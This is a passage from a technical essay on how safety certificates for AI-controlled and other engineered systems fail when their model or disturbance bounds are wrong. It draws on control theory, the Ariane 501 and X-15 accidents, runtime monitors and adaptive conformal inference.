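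Nobody can justify an exact prior for something like a failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues developed at City University in London, lets the assessor state only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the system contains no fault that could make it fail. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

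With that 90% prior probability, after t hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next t hours is at most about 2.6% instead of 50%. To get the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, the assessor needs about 39 million failure-free hours instead of a billion. Prior evidence helps less if the aim is 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% just above that limit, where failures are hardest to detect, and the test still takes about 750 million hours instead of three billion.

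For a certificate that relies on a world model, the 90% is the weak point because it also has to cover the bound on disturbances, which the test was supposed to check. Someone has to estimate how likely that bound is to be right, and the calculation uses that estimate without testing it.

Caution can also distort a decision. Suppose an old controller failed twice in 10,000 hours and a new one has run for 10,000 hours without failing. The new controller's upper limit is three failures per 10,000 hours, so someone who compared that limit with the old controller's observed rate of two would keep the controller with the worse record. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing upper limits with observed rates in this way, and adds that combining several upper limits compounds the pessimism. If ten components run together for 3,000 hours without a failure, each has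 an upper limit of one failure in 1,000 hours. Adding the ten limits gives one failure in 100 hours for the whole machine, but the machine has also run for 3,000 hours without failing, so its own limit is one in 1,000. A verifier that adds component limits could therefore reject a machine that the same data support.

### How scientists' error bars have fared

A bound from physics or expert judgement often starts from a measured value with a stated error. Scientists have since remeasured many quantities more precisely, so historical records show how reliable stated errors tend to be.

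Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared published values of constants such as the speed of light with later, better ones. Their surprise index is the share of cases in which the better value lies outside the range that should contain it 98% of the time. If the stated errors were right, the index would be about 2%, but it was generally higher. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended a speed of light of 299,776 km/s, give or take 4. The value accepted today is more than 16 km/s higher, about four times the stated error. Several experiments of the period agreed on the low figure, so their agreement was poor evidence that it was right.

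*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) studied a much larger sample of 41,000 measurements, covering 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. Bailey took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined stated uncertainty. If the errors followed a bell curve, the result would exceed five about once in 1.7 million pairs. Disagreements that large were up to 100,000 times as common, or roughly one pair in 20 at worst. The differences often nearly followed a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve.

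Widening a safety margin from five standard deviations to ten makes a miss practically impossible if errors follow a bell curve, but only about halves the number of misses if they follow a Cauchy distribution. Doubling a bound is therefore weak protection against an effect that the original analysis left out.

The rates do not apply to engineering. Scientists usually state a standard error, which they expect the actual error to exceed about a third of the time, whereas engineers choose limits that they hope nothing will exceed. Engineers also revise a limit such as the gust table after decades of routine measurements, while many scientific measurements are among the first of their kind. A bound on the error of a new AI system's world model resembles a first measurement more than the gust table. The scientific record is a good reason to doubt a bound that rests on one analysis, but engineers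 cannot use it to determine how large the allowance should be.

### Certifying part of a world model

Data may still confirm parts of a model even if they cannot confirm the whole. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the theorem by Richens and colleagues about the world models inside capable agents. That theorem assumes that the agent performs well on every goal up to a certain length. Lu and colleagues prove that a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions by a fixed rule from its current state and goal will fall below any given standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify one transition probability at a time, which is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

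Suppose starting the cooling pump moves a warm tank to "cool" within a minute 34% of the time. An auditor asks the agent to choose between two goals for nine attempts, either no successes or exactly one, then between exactly one and exactly two, and so on. An agent that knows the true probability prefers the higher number until the choice between three and four, where it prefers three. This implies that the agent puts the probability between 30% and 40%, and the method's estimate is the midpoint, 35%.

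More attempts give a finer scale. For an agent with no shortfall in performance, the error after n attempts is at most 1/(2(n + 1)), or about half a percentage point for n = 100. If the agent's success rate on these goals falls short of the best possible by up to a fraction δ, the limit becomes

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

where P is the true probability. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, Lu and colleagues report a limit of 0.67% at n = 100, compared with 5.31% from the earlier theorem. They also tested agents in a maze with 625 states. When a key and a door lay on certified transitions, the agent reached them by nearly the best route. When the task depended on transitions that had failed certification, it behaved erratically and often went round in circles.

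To certify a transition, the auditor must already know its true probability, at least approximately, because the method issues a certificate only if the agent's choices are consistent with that figure. Lu and colleagues suggest taking the figure from a simulator, logged data or a targeted experiment, so the certificate depends on how good that source is. For rare events, the 3/n rule applies again. An auditor would need about 500,000 attempts per series to reduce the error to one in a million, and about three million recorded trials without the event to show that its true probability is no higher than one in a million.

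Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions without a certificate, because poor performance there could come from a wrong model or from bad planning. They call the result a "scoped audit". A verifier could use it by assuming that an uncertified transition could lead to any state and approving only plans that avoid such transitions. This can work in a maze where the agent decides where to go. In a hospital, a patient or a power cut can put the system into a state that its plan avoided, so the verifier would need a bound on how often that happens.

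## What happens when a bound is wrong

When a system leaves the conditions its certificate covers, the proof no longer applies, and the result can be anything from a slightly worse outcome to a complete loss of control. Engineers can often use control theory to predict which is more likely. The outcome depends on the size of the error, and sometimes more on which part of the model is wrong.

### Two errors in the corridor

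The original certificate for the corridor robot set the position limit at five times the largest push, or 0.5 m for pushes of up to 0.1 m. If the equation is right but pushes can reach 0.15 m, 50% more than the engineer assumed, the limit also rises by 50%, to 0.75 m. The walls at 0.6 m would stop the robot before it got that far, so such limits are easier to compare if the robot is crossing an open hall.

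Now suppose the pushes do stay within 0.1 m, but the equation leaves out a term:

x(k+1) = 0.8 x(k) + c x(k−1) + w(k)

A floor that slopes away from the centre line could have this effect if its pull took one step to act. When the last two positions are both within L of the centre line, the next one is within (0.8 + c)L + 0.1. This is no more than L if L is at least 0.1/(0.2 − c), which is 2 m when c is 0.15. A steady push of 0.1 m moves the robot towards 2 m, the only position where the steering balances the combined effect of the push and the slope.

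When c is 0.2, the slope cancels the steering at every steady offset, so the denominator is zero and there is no limit. A steady push of 0.1 m moves the robot outwards by about 8 cm a step for as long as the push lasts. Even a steady push of 1 mm moves it by about 0.8 mm a step.

| Largest push | Omitted term c | Position limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0.5 m |
| 0.15 m | 0 | 0.75 m |
| 0.10 m | 0.10 | 1 m |
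| 0.10 m | 0.15 | 2 m |
| 0.10 m | 0.19 | 10 m |
| 0.10 m | 0.20 | none |

Normal driving would hardly reveal the error, as with the worn wheels in an earlier example. Changing c from 0.15 to 0.2 alters the next position by at most 5 mm while the robot stays within 0.1 m of the centre line. A longer log does not remove the bias error if the fitted equation omits the term.

### The small-gain theorem

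The engineer might try to count the omitted term as an extra push. If c is 0.2, the term adds up to 0.1 m when the robot is 0.5 m out. This brings the total push to 0.2 m and raises the limit to 1 m. At 1 m the term adds up to 0.2 m, which raises the limit to 1.5 m, and the limit keeps growing without end. If c is 0.15, the successive limits are 0.5, 0.875 and 1.156 m, and they approach 2 m. Each increase is 5c times the previous one, so the limits settle only if 5c is less than one.

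The small-gain theorem generalizes this reasoning to a loop of two stable parts in which each part's output feeds the other. A part's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If the product of the two gains is less than one, the loop is stable, because any signal that goes around it comes back smaller.

In symbols, let M be the controlled system as modelled, with gain γ, and let Δ be everything the model omits, with a gain of at most δ. An outside disturbance w produces a response z = M(w + Δz). Writing ‖z‖ for the size of a signal,

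‖z‖ ≤ γ(‖w‖ + δ‖z‖), and so, if γδ < 1, ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖/(1 − γδ).

For the robot, γ is 5 because a steady push moves it five times as far, δ is c, and ‖w‖ is 0.1 m. The formula gives 0.5/(1 − 5c), the same limits as in the table.

The theorem is useful for certificates because it requires only a limit on how large Δ can be, not knowledge of Δ itself. It also has a converse. NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025), a set of workshop slides, presents the condition for a linear loop as both necessary and sufficient for stability across the whole uncertainty set. The proof constructs an uncertainty that destabilises the loop, which engineers can then study in more realistic simulations. LibreTexts' *Appendix* describes the same construction for systems with several inputs and outputs. If the system's gain is greater than one at even one frequency, some Δ with a gain below one makes the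 loop unstable. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* uses a modified version of the theorem to obtain necessary and sufficient conditions for those wider classes.

So if the bound on Δ is too large for the theorem, at least one system in the uncertainty set is unstable. The theorem doesn't establish whether the real machine is such a system. Suppose c is −0.2, so that the floor slopes towards the centre line. The product of the gains is one, as it is for +0.2, but this robot is stable and stays within about 0.25 m, half the original limit. The theorem gives the same result for both floors because it uses only the size of the error. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a bound on a frequency response can likewise give conservative results because it contains no information about phase, the timing of the error relative to the signal.

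The theorem also doesn't show how quickly an offset grows when c is outside the bound. If c is 0.25, an offset doubles about every 18 steps, or in less than two seconds at ten steps a second. If c is 0.201, doubling takes about 83 seconds, which might be long enough for someone to notice and stop the robot. A certificate that relies on the theorem covers neither case.

### Failure in proportion to the error

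Engineers have a name for the property that kept the first error mild. A system is input-to-state stable if its distance from the target is never more than the sum of two amounts. One depends on where the system started and fades to zero. The other depends only on the largest disturbance so far, and shrinks to zero as that disturbance does. For the robot without the omitted term,

|x(k)| ≤ 0.8^k × |x(0)| + 5 × (largest push so far)

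This holds for any pushes, so it remains true when the engineer's figure of 0.1 m is wrong. If the certificate included this result, an operator would know what to expect from pushes of 0.11 m or 0.3 m. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) describe a closely related idea, input-output stability, as the requirement that small inputs produce correspondingly small outputs. They measure the correspondence with a gain function, which need not be linear.

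Proportionate failure can still be serious. With c at 0.15, the robot is input-to-state stable, but the factor is 20 instead of 5. If the pushes are also 0.15 m, the limit is 3 m.

Some systems that look stable lack this property. If the robot's steering can correct by at most 0.04 m per step, the robot is safe as long as no push exceeds 0.04 m. Under a steady push of 0.05 m per step, the steering falls short by at least 0.01 m each time, and the robot drifts away without limit. Here a 25% error in the disturbance bound is enough to lose control, even though the engineer's equation is correct near the centre line. Most real actuators have similar limits.

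Input-to-state stability is also a property of an equation. If an engineer proves it for the robot with c set to zero, the proof doesn't apply when c is really 0.2. Input-to-state stability protects against errors in the size of w, but someone still has to bound the unmodelled dynamics.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

A controller can be the best possible one for its model and still fail after a tiny change to the machine. The linear quadratic regulator, which minimises an average cost, tolerates substantial errors if it can measure every state. For example, the strength of its commands can be wrong by a factor of two. But engineers usually have to estimate some states from noisy measurements. The standard design, called LQG, does this with a Kalman filter, which is the optimal estimator when the noise is Gaussian and the model is right. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins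 for LQG regulators*, showed that this combination has no guaranteed margin of error.

The proof is a counterexample with only two states. Let m be the actuator's real strength divided by the strength in the model, so m is one if the model is exact. The controlled system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m) × d × f > 0, which means m < 1 + 1/(d × f)

Here f = 2 + √(4 + q), where q is the weight the designer puts on errors, and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the intensity of the random disturbances in the model. If q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10, and an actuator 1% stronger than expected is enough to make the system unstable. If q and σ are both 9,600, f and d are both 100, and 0.01% is enough. The designer can make the margin arbitrarily small by choosing larger values of q and σ. In every case, the nominal system is stable and the controller is optimal.

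In this example, a more cautious assumption about noise makes the controller less tolerant of errors in the model. With q at 60, raising the assumed noise σ from 60 to 9,600 cuts the tolerated error in the actuator from 1% to 0.1%. Doyle notes that designers had often regarded such adjustments as a way to make a controller less sensitive. He concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design.

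### Adaptive controllers that drift

Adaptive controllers seem better able to cope with a wrong model, because they adjust their own parameters during operation. By 1980 researchers had proved several of them stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree (roughly, how many stages of lag separate a command from the response) and an upper limit on the plant's order. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens when a real machine violates those assumptions.

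The main example is a machine that the designer models with a single lag. The real machine has an additional, well-damped lag that leaves slow signals unchanged and affects only fast ones. The controller compares the machine's output with the output of a reference model, multiplies the difference by other signals in the loop, and changes its parameters at a rate given by the product. If the model is right and nothing disturbs the machine, the difference dies away and the parameters stop changing.

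With a persistent disturbance, the error never dies away. The same oscillation appears in both the error and the signal that multiplies it, so their product has a nonzero average. The parameters keep moving in one direction, which raises the feedback gain until it excites the lag left out of the model. Rohrs and colleagues simulated this with several commands and disturbances.

| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
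|---|---|---|
| Fast oscillation (2.6 cycles a second) | None | Unstable |
| Slower oscillation (1.3 cycles a second) | None | No instability during the run |
| Constant | Fast oscillation | Unstable |
| Constant | Slower oscillation | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| Zero | Constant | Output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

In the last two runs, the output looked steady while a parameter drifted towards the value at which control fails, so an operator who watched only the output would be misled. A weaker disturbance only delays instability, so no positive bound on the disturbance would have been safe. The time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so a disturbance one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long.

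The small-gain theorem helps explain why the old proofs did not carry over. Rohrs and colleagues proved that the adaptation mechanism contains two operations with infinite gain. A loop with infinite gain cannot meet the condition γδ < 1 for any δ above zero, so the theorem cannot guarantee stability if there are even slight unmodelled dynamics. The earlier proofs relied on different properties, which the extra lag removed.

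Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the algorithms of the time with confidence. Researchers have since modified those algorithms, but according to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, useful margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem long after the theory's foundations were laid in the early 1980s. The thesis offers a solution for linear systems whose states the controller can measure.

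### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence because a number exceeded limits it had stayed within on every flight of the previous model, Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

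One routine computed a value called BH, which is related to horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in such conversions and added protection for four. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they judged that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was correct for BH on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and BH overflowed about 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition command.

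The backup unit failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, since both ran the same software. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow and broke apart.

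Without the overflow caused by the wrong bound, both units would have kept working. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board lists the overflow and the missing protection against it as the primary technical causes. The overflow destroyed the rocket in combination with a specification that required the processor to shut down after any software exception, a decision that the Board says "finally proved fatal". The designers had in mind random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup makes sense. The routine that failed was also useless after lift-off. It kept running because Ariane 4 had needed it to restart a late countdown quickly, which Ariane 5 did not require.

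If the software had replaced the excessive value with 32,767, or the unit had kept sending its best estimate, the error would probably not have affected the flight. The computers stopped because the bound was wrong, but an otherwise harmless excess led to the loss of the rocket only because the rule was to shut down after such an error. The Board did not try to divide the blame in percentages, and there is no sensible way to do so when several conditions were each necessary.

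A bound can also stop being justified without anyone changing it, as happened here. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody compared the old range with the new flight path. The Board found that the volume of documentation had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. A ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues count writing assumptions down as an advantage of their approach, but doing so would have helped here only if someone had rechecked the assumption for the new rocket.

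### The last flight of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. The third one built had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller increased its gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. Its designers did not need to know the aerodynamics accurately in advance. In a simulator, it gave acceptable handling even with aerodynamic properties that made the unaided aircraft impossible to fly.

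The controller handled the limits of its actuators less well. They could move the control surfaces at no more than 26 degrees a second. A large command could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation that the controller used as a warning. The controller then raised the gain when it should have lowered it. Pitch and roll shared the same control surfaces, so saturation in one could leave the pilot without control in the other. NASA reports that the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

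On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took off on the aircraft's 65th flight, which Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. About a minute after launch, arcing in a piece of experimental equipment disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes, during which Adams had no reliable control. Nobody had tested the equipment for high-altitude conditions. The aircraft drifted sideways, and Adams probably misread an instrument that had two display modes. The aircraft then entered a spin at almost five times the speed of sound.

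The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up. Barshi and colleagues attribute its destruction to the structural loads from this oscillation. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the first malfunctions appeared. They also think the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the adaptive system as procedure required.

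An earlier reconstruction gives the model a larger role. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. This took the aircraft's behaviour far outside the model used to design the controller. The simulation reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the oscillation, but not the excessive rolling during a planned manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin. They also assumed the 80% figure, and Barshi and colleagues instead describe an intermittent electrical disturbance.

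Dydek and colleagues found that a modern adaptive controller, whose stability proof allows for saturation, recovered from the same simulated fault. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. One simulated fault is not enough evidence for that claim, particularly since the designers of the new controller knew which fault to allow for.

A wrong bound thus explains little of how the aircraft came to spin. The untested equipment, the display and the decisions on the ground matter more for that part of the flight. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise points to failures in electrical power, flight control and instrumentation, and to a poorly designed interface. A false design assumption mattered much more in the break-up after the spin. The method of adjusting the gain worked only while the actuators could keep up with the commands,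 and in the dive they could not. Engineers already knew about this weakness, so the accident is poor evidence about undiscovered errors. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), it was the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

### The price of a larger bound

The obvious remedy is to assume a larger bound from the start. In the corridor, an engineer can keep the 0.5 m limit and allow for an omitted term c of up to 0.15 by making the steering stronger. If the controller removes a fraction κ of the offset at each step, the limit is 0.1/(κ − c), so κ has to rise from 0.2 to 0.35. The robot then swerves more sharply, and errors in its position sensor move it more.

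Stronger steering also makes other omissions more dangerous. If the controller acts on the position from three steps earlier, as in a previous example, removing more than about 44% of that old offset makes the robot swing wider and wider even in still air. Designers also generally have to trade performance against tolerance for model error. LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* shows that a performance requirement limiting the effect of disturbances can take the same mathematical form as a limit on model error, so the small-gain theorem applies to both.

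If the pushes can be large enough, no controller can guarantee that the robot avoids the walls. Suppose the engineer knows about the three-step delay and wants to allow for pushes of 0.15 m. The robot starts on the centre line. During its first four steps, the controller has no information about any push, so it gives the same commands whether the pushes are to the left or to the right. Four pushes of 0.15 m add up to 0.6 m, and in at least one of the two directions the robot reaches the wall before the controller can react. This is true of any controller, including one trained by machine learning.

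With this delay, even the best controller can only keep the robot within four times the largest push. It can therefore guarantee that the robot stays in the corridor if the bound on pushes is 0.14 m, but not if it is 0.15 m. To handle pushes of 0.15 m, someone would have to widen the corridor or install a faster sensor, or else keep the robot out of draughty buildings.

A large bound can also fail because it has the wrong shape. Lall (2001), in *LFTs and robustness*, warns that designing for every system within a fixed distance of the model allows too much uncertainty where the response is small. Suppose a machine's response is 10 for slow commands and 0.1 for fast ones. An allowance of 0.2 is 2% of the slow response but twice the fast one, so the design must also handle machines that respond to fast commands in the opposite direction. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic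 Systems and Control*, note that models are commonly accurate at low frequencies and less accurate at high ones. Engineers therefore let the allowance vary with frequency, which preserves performance but requires them to justify a whole curve instead of one number.

These drawbacks give engineers a reason to prefer a smaller bound. On the X-15, the filter that stopped the controller from shaking the tail structure had to be so strong that its delay caused other oscillations. NASA reports that the engineers reached an acceptable compromise only after weakening the filter's protection and lowering the range of gains. They made this compromise openly, based on tests.

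The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board learned that the engineers had not protected every conversion because they had a target of using no more than 80% of the computer's capacity. Protecting BH would have used some of that capacity, and they left it unprotected because they judged that it had a large margin. The Board does not suggest that anyone made this judgement in bad faith, but the target gave the engineers a reason to look for variables that did not need protection.

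A developer whose verifier rejects an AI system would be in a similar position. Redesigning the system or restricting where it may operate could take months and reduce its value, but asking the experts whether the disturbance bound has to be so large might take only an afternoon. If they agree to 0.14 m instead of 0.15 m, the verifier can certify the corridor robot, even if nobody has measured anything new.

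## Whether bounds can be kept current during operation

An engineer who suspects that a bound is too small can keep checking it after the robot enters service. A runtime monitor compares observations with the model and raises an alarm if they don't match. A simpler, trusted backup controller then takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a backup because switching an AI system off can be dangerous, for instance in a moving car. In their driving example, the backup has a more limited specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. Ammann describes a version in which one certificate covers the main controller, the monitor and the backup.

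### Switching while recovery is still possible

The usual design is the simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. An advanced controller, perhaps a neural network, normally drives the machine, and nobody has to verify it. A decision module hands control to a verified baseline controller if the advanced one could soon cause an accident. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain that checking whether the next state is safe isn't enough, because the machine's inertia may make an accident unavoidable by the time that check fails.

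Suppose a robot drives towards a closed door at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 m to stop. At ten time steps a second, it covers 0.2 m per step. A correct module checks whether the robot could still stop after one more step at full speed, and brakes as soon as the door is less than 2.2 m away. A module that checked only the next position would start braking 0.2 m from the door, too late to stop.

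Engineers find it hard to build a verified baseline controller for a machine with nonlinear dynamics. Mehmood and colleagues avoid the need for one by checking plans during operation. At each step, an unverified baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the advanced controller's choice and brings the machine to a place where it can stay, such as the side of the road. The decision module tests the sequence against the model for every disturbance in the uncertainty set. If the sequence passes, the machine carries out the first command and the module stores the rest. If it fails, or the test takes too long, the machine follows the last stored sequence.

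The machine therefore always has a tested fallback, and Mehmood and colleagues prove that it stays safe whatever the two controllers do. In their simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks, two aircraft collided when the tests were left out, but with the tests 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this design to answer the objection that proofs will cover only short periods. While the advanced controller is in charge, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the system a couple of steps from now, which is much less work than predicting what a neural network will do in an hour. But the claim about the backup has no time limit, because Mehmood and colleagues require each stored command sequence to keep the machine safe forever if the machine keeps repeating the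 last command. A parked car, for example, meets this condition only if the model is right that nothing will hit it.

The tests also assume an accurate model, which Mehmood and colleagues consider reasonable because ordinary control theory assumes one too. If the floor in front of the door is wet and the brakes are half as strong as the model assumes, the robot needs 4 m to stop. The module still starts braking about 2.2 m from the door, so the robot hits the door at more than 1.3 m/s.

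### Monitors derived from a proof

A monitor can look for such errors directly by checking whether the machine behaves as the model predicts. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) illustrates the need for this by pointing out that renaming a file with a proof about a bouncing ball to "car" and proving it again doesn't make any car safer. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a theorem prover to turn a verified model into a test that a computer can run on successive measurements. If the measurements pass, the safety proof applies to what the machine has just done.

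Their running example is a water tank. Let x be the amount of water, m the most the tank can hold, and f the flow into the tank, which is negative when water drains out. The controller acts at least once every ε seconds, and it may choose any flow that satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The upper limit stops the tank from overflowing before the controller's next decision. The derived test checks that the flow was in this range, that the controller acted on time, and that the new amount equals the old amount plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time. Real monitors need some slack in the last comparison. Mitsch and Platzer derive the test automatically because people easily get the details wrong, for example by checking a condition only at the end of an interval when it must also hold at the start.

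Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9, and its controller acts every two seconds. The controller may choose an inflow of up to 0.5 litres a second. If it chooses the maximum and a worn valve lets in an extra 0.1 litres a second, the total after two seconds is 10.2 litres. The tank overflows before the monitor detects the mismatch.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which allows for a stated deviation from the model before the controller acts. With an allowance of 0.1 litres a second, the highest permitted inflow falls to 0.4 litres a second, and the tank no longer overflows. If the valve's actual deviation is 0.2, the tank overflows again. They acknowledge that no monitor can guarantee safety if the real system may deviate from the model without limit. In that case, a monitor can only start the best available response as early as possible.

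The monitor needs its own uncertainty bound, which someone has to justify from physics, expert judgement or data. This is easier to justify than a bound for a whole run, because it only has to cover the time until the next check.

### Late alarms and unsuitable backups

Measurement noise can delay an alarm. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels have worn, so that 84% of its offset remains after each step instead of 80%. A monitor multiplies the old offset by 0.8, subtracts the result from the new offset, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds the 0.1 m limit on pushes. With perfect measurements and a steady push of 0.1 m, the monitor would detect the wear on the second step.

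If noise can shift each comparison by up to 9 mm, the engineer has to raise the threshold to 109 mm to prevent false alarms. The alarm is then certain only when the wear adds more than 18 mm to the comparison, which happens once the robot is more than 0.45 m from the centre line. That leaves about a second to stop it. If the noise can reach 13 mm, the alarm is certain only beyond 0.65 m, which is past the wall, so the robot could crash without an alarm.

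A timely alarm helps only if the backup can still control the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, note that the simplex architecture copes well with faulty software but may fail after physical damage, because designers derive the backup and the switching limits from a model of the undamaged machine. They add a monitor that estimates how far the machine has departed from the model, and a backup that tolerates such departures. Their proof assumes known limits on the departures, a minimum time between failures, and working sensors and actuators.

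### Adjusting the margin as errors arrive

Instead of raising an alarm, a monitor can widen the safety margin when the model's predictions get worse. Ordinary conformal prediction sets its margin from past errors but requires exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption. Their method keeps a working miss rate α_t, which sets the margin at step t, and updates it after each outcome:

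α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate and γ is the step size. The term err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. A lower α_t gives a wider margin. With a target of 20% and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore cancels four hits, which keeps the long-run miss rate at 20%.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

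(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(Tγ)

The proof relies on α_t never moving far outside the range from 0 to 1. If α_t falls below 0, the margin is infinite, so the next outcome must be a hit, which pushes α_t back up. If it rises above 1, the margin is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss, which pushes it back down. Each miss in excess of the target lowers α_t by a fixed amount, and α_t can't fall far below 0, so the number of excess misses is limited. The proof requires no assumption about where the data come from.

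For a target of 20%, a step size of 0.05 and an initial α_t of 0.2, the bound gives these limits.

| Steps | Highest average miss rate the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% (no useful limit) |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% |
| 10,000 | 20.2% |

The 37% limit is somewhat loose for the first 100 steps. Since α_t starts at 0.2 and cannot fall below −0.05, the same argument gives a limit of 25%. But the limit is 42% for 100 steps that follow a quiet period. While there are no misses, α_t keeps rising and the margin keeps shrinking, so a long quiet period can leave the robot with almost no margin when conditions change.

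None of these figures limits the chance of a miss at any single step. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker because it holds only on average over the stream of data. As with ordinary conformal prediction, all the misses could fall in the most dangerous situations, such as when the robot is beside a wall.

A very low target doesn't solve the problem. With a target of one miss in a million, a single miss pushes α_t below zero, and it takes about a million steps to recover. The margin is infinite while α_t is below zero, so at ten steps a second, a robot that had to keep that margin could not move for about 28 hours.

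The method can perform much better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès tested it on share price volatility, with a target of 90% coverage and a step size of 0.005. With these settings, the guarantee allows an average miss rate of up to 46% over the first 500 trading days. Coverage over two-year windows nevertheless stayed close to 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with a fixed α_t failed.

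### A slippery patch that the ensemble missed

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, applied adaptive conformal inference to robots with learned world models. Such a model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state. When the next image arrives, a second network computes its latent state. The distance between the predicted and computed states is the prediction error, and the method uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction.

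A learned safety function scores each latent state. A negative score means that the robot will fail even if it responds as well as possible. Cao and Bansal search the area within the radius for the state with the lowest score. If that score is too low, a safety policy takes over. They compared their filter with three others:

- LatentSafe scores the predicted state and makes no allowance for error.
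- UNISafe trains an ensemble, a group of models that make the same prediction, and treats a state as unsafe if they disagree strongly about it.
- ACoFi adjusts its safety threshold when the safety function is inconsistent with the target used to train it.

In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid obstacles. Its world model learned from 1,500 drives on a normal surface. Cao and Bansal then added a slippery region in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car hit an obstacle with each of the three other filters. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its alarm threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the slippery region than outside it. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the region, because the safety function and its training target contained the same error. The observed prediction error rose sharply on entry, and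 Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

Ensemble members trained on the same drives can all learn the same wrong speed. Similarly, if five engineers each fitted the corridor equation to a log from before the wheels wore, they would agree on a factor of about 0.8. Their agreement would show that the log was long enough, but not how the wheels had changed since then.

### Forecasts that drift back to the familiar

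Disagreement among an ensemble's predictors is also an unreliable measure of error in longer forecasts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used kind of latent world model on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They trained each model five times and used ensembles of five predictors. They then had the models forecast 50 steps ahead without new images, starting from both familiar and unfamiliar states, and ran the same actions in the simulator for comparison.

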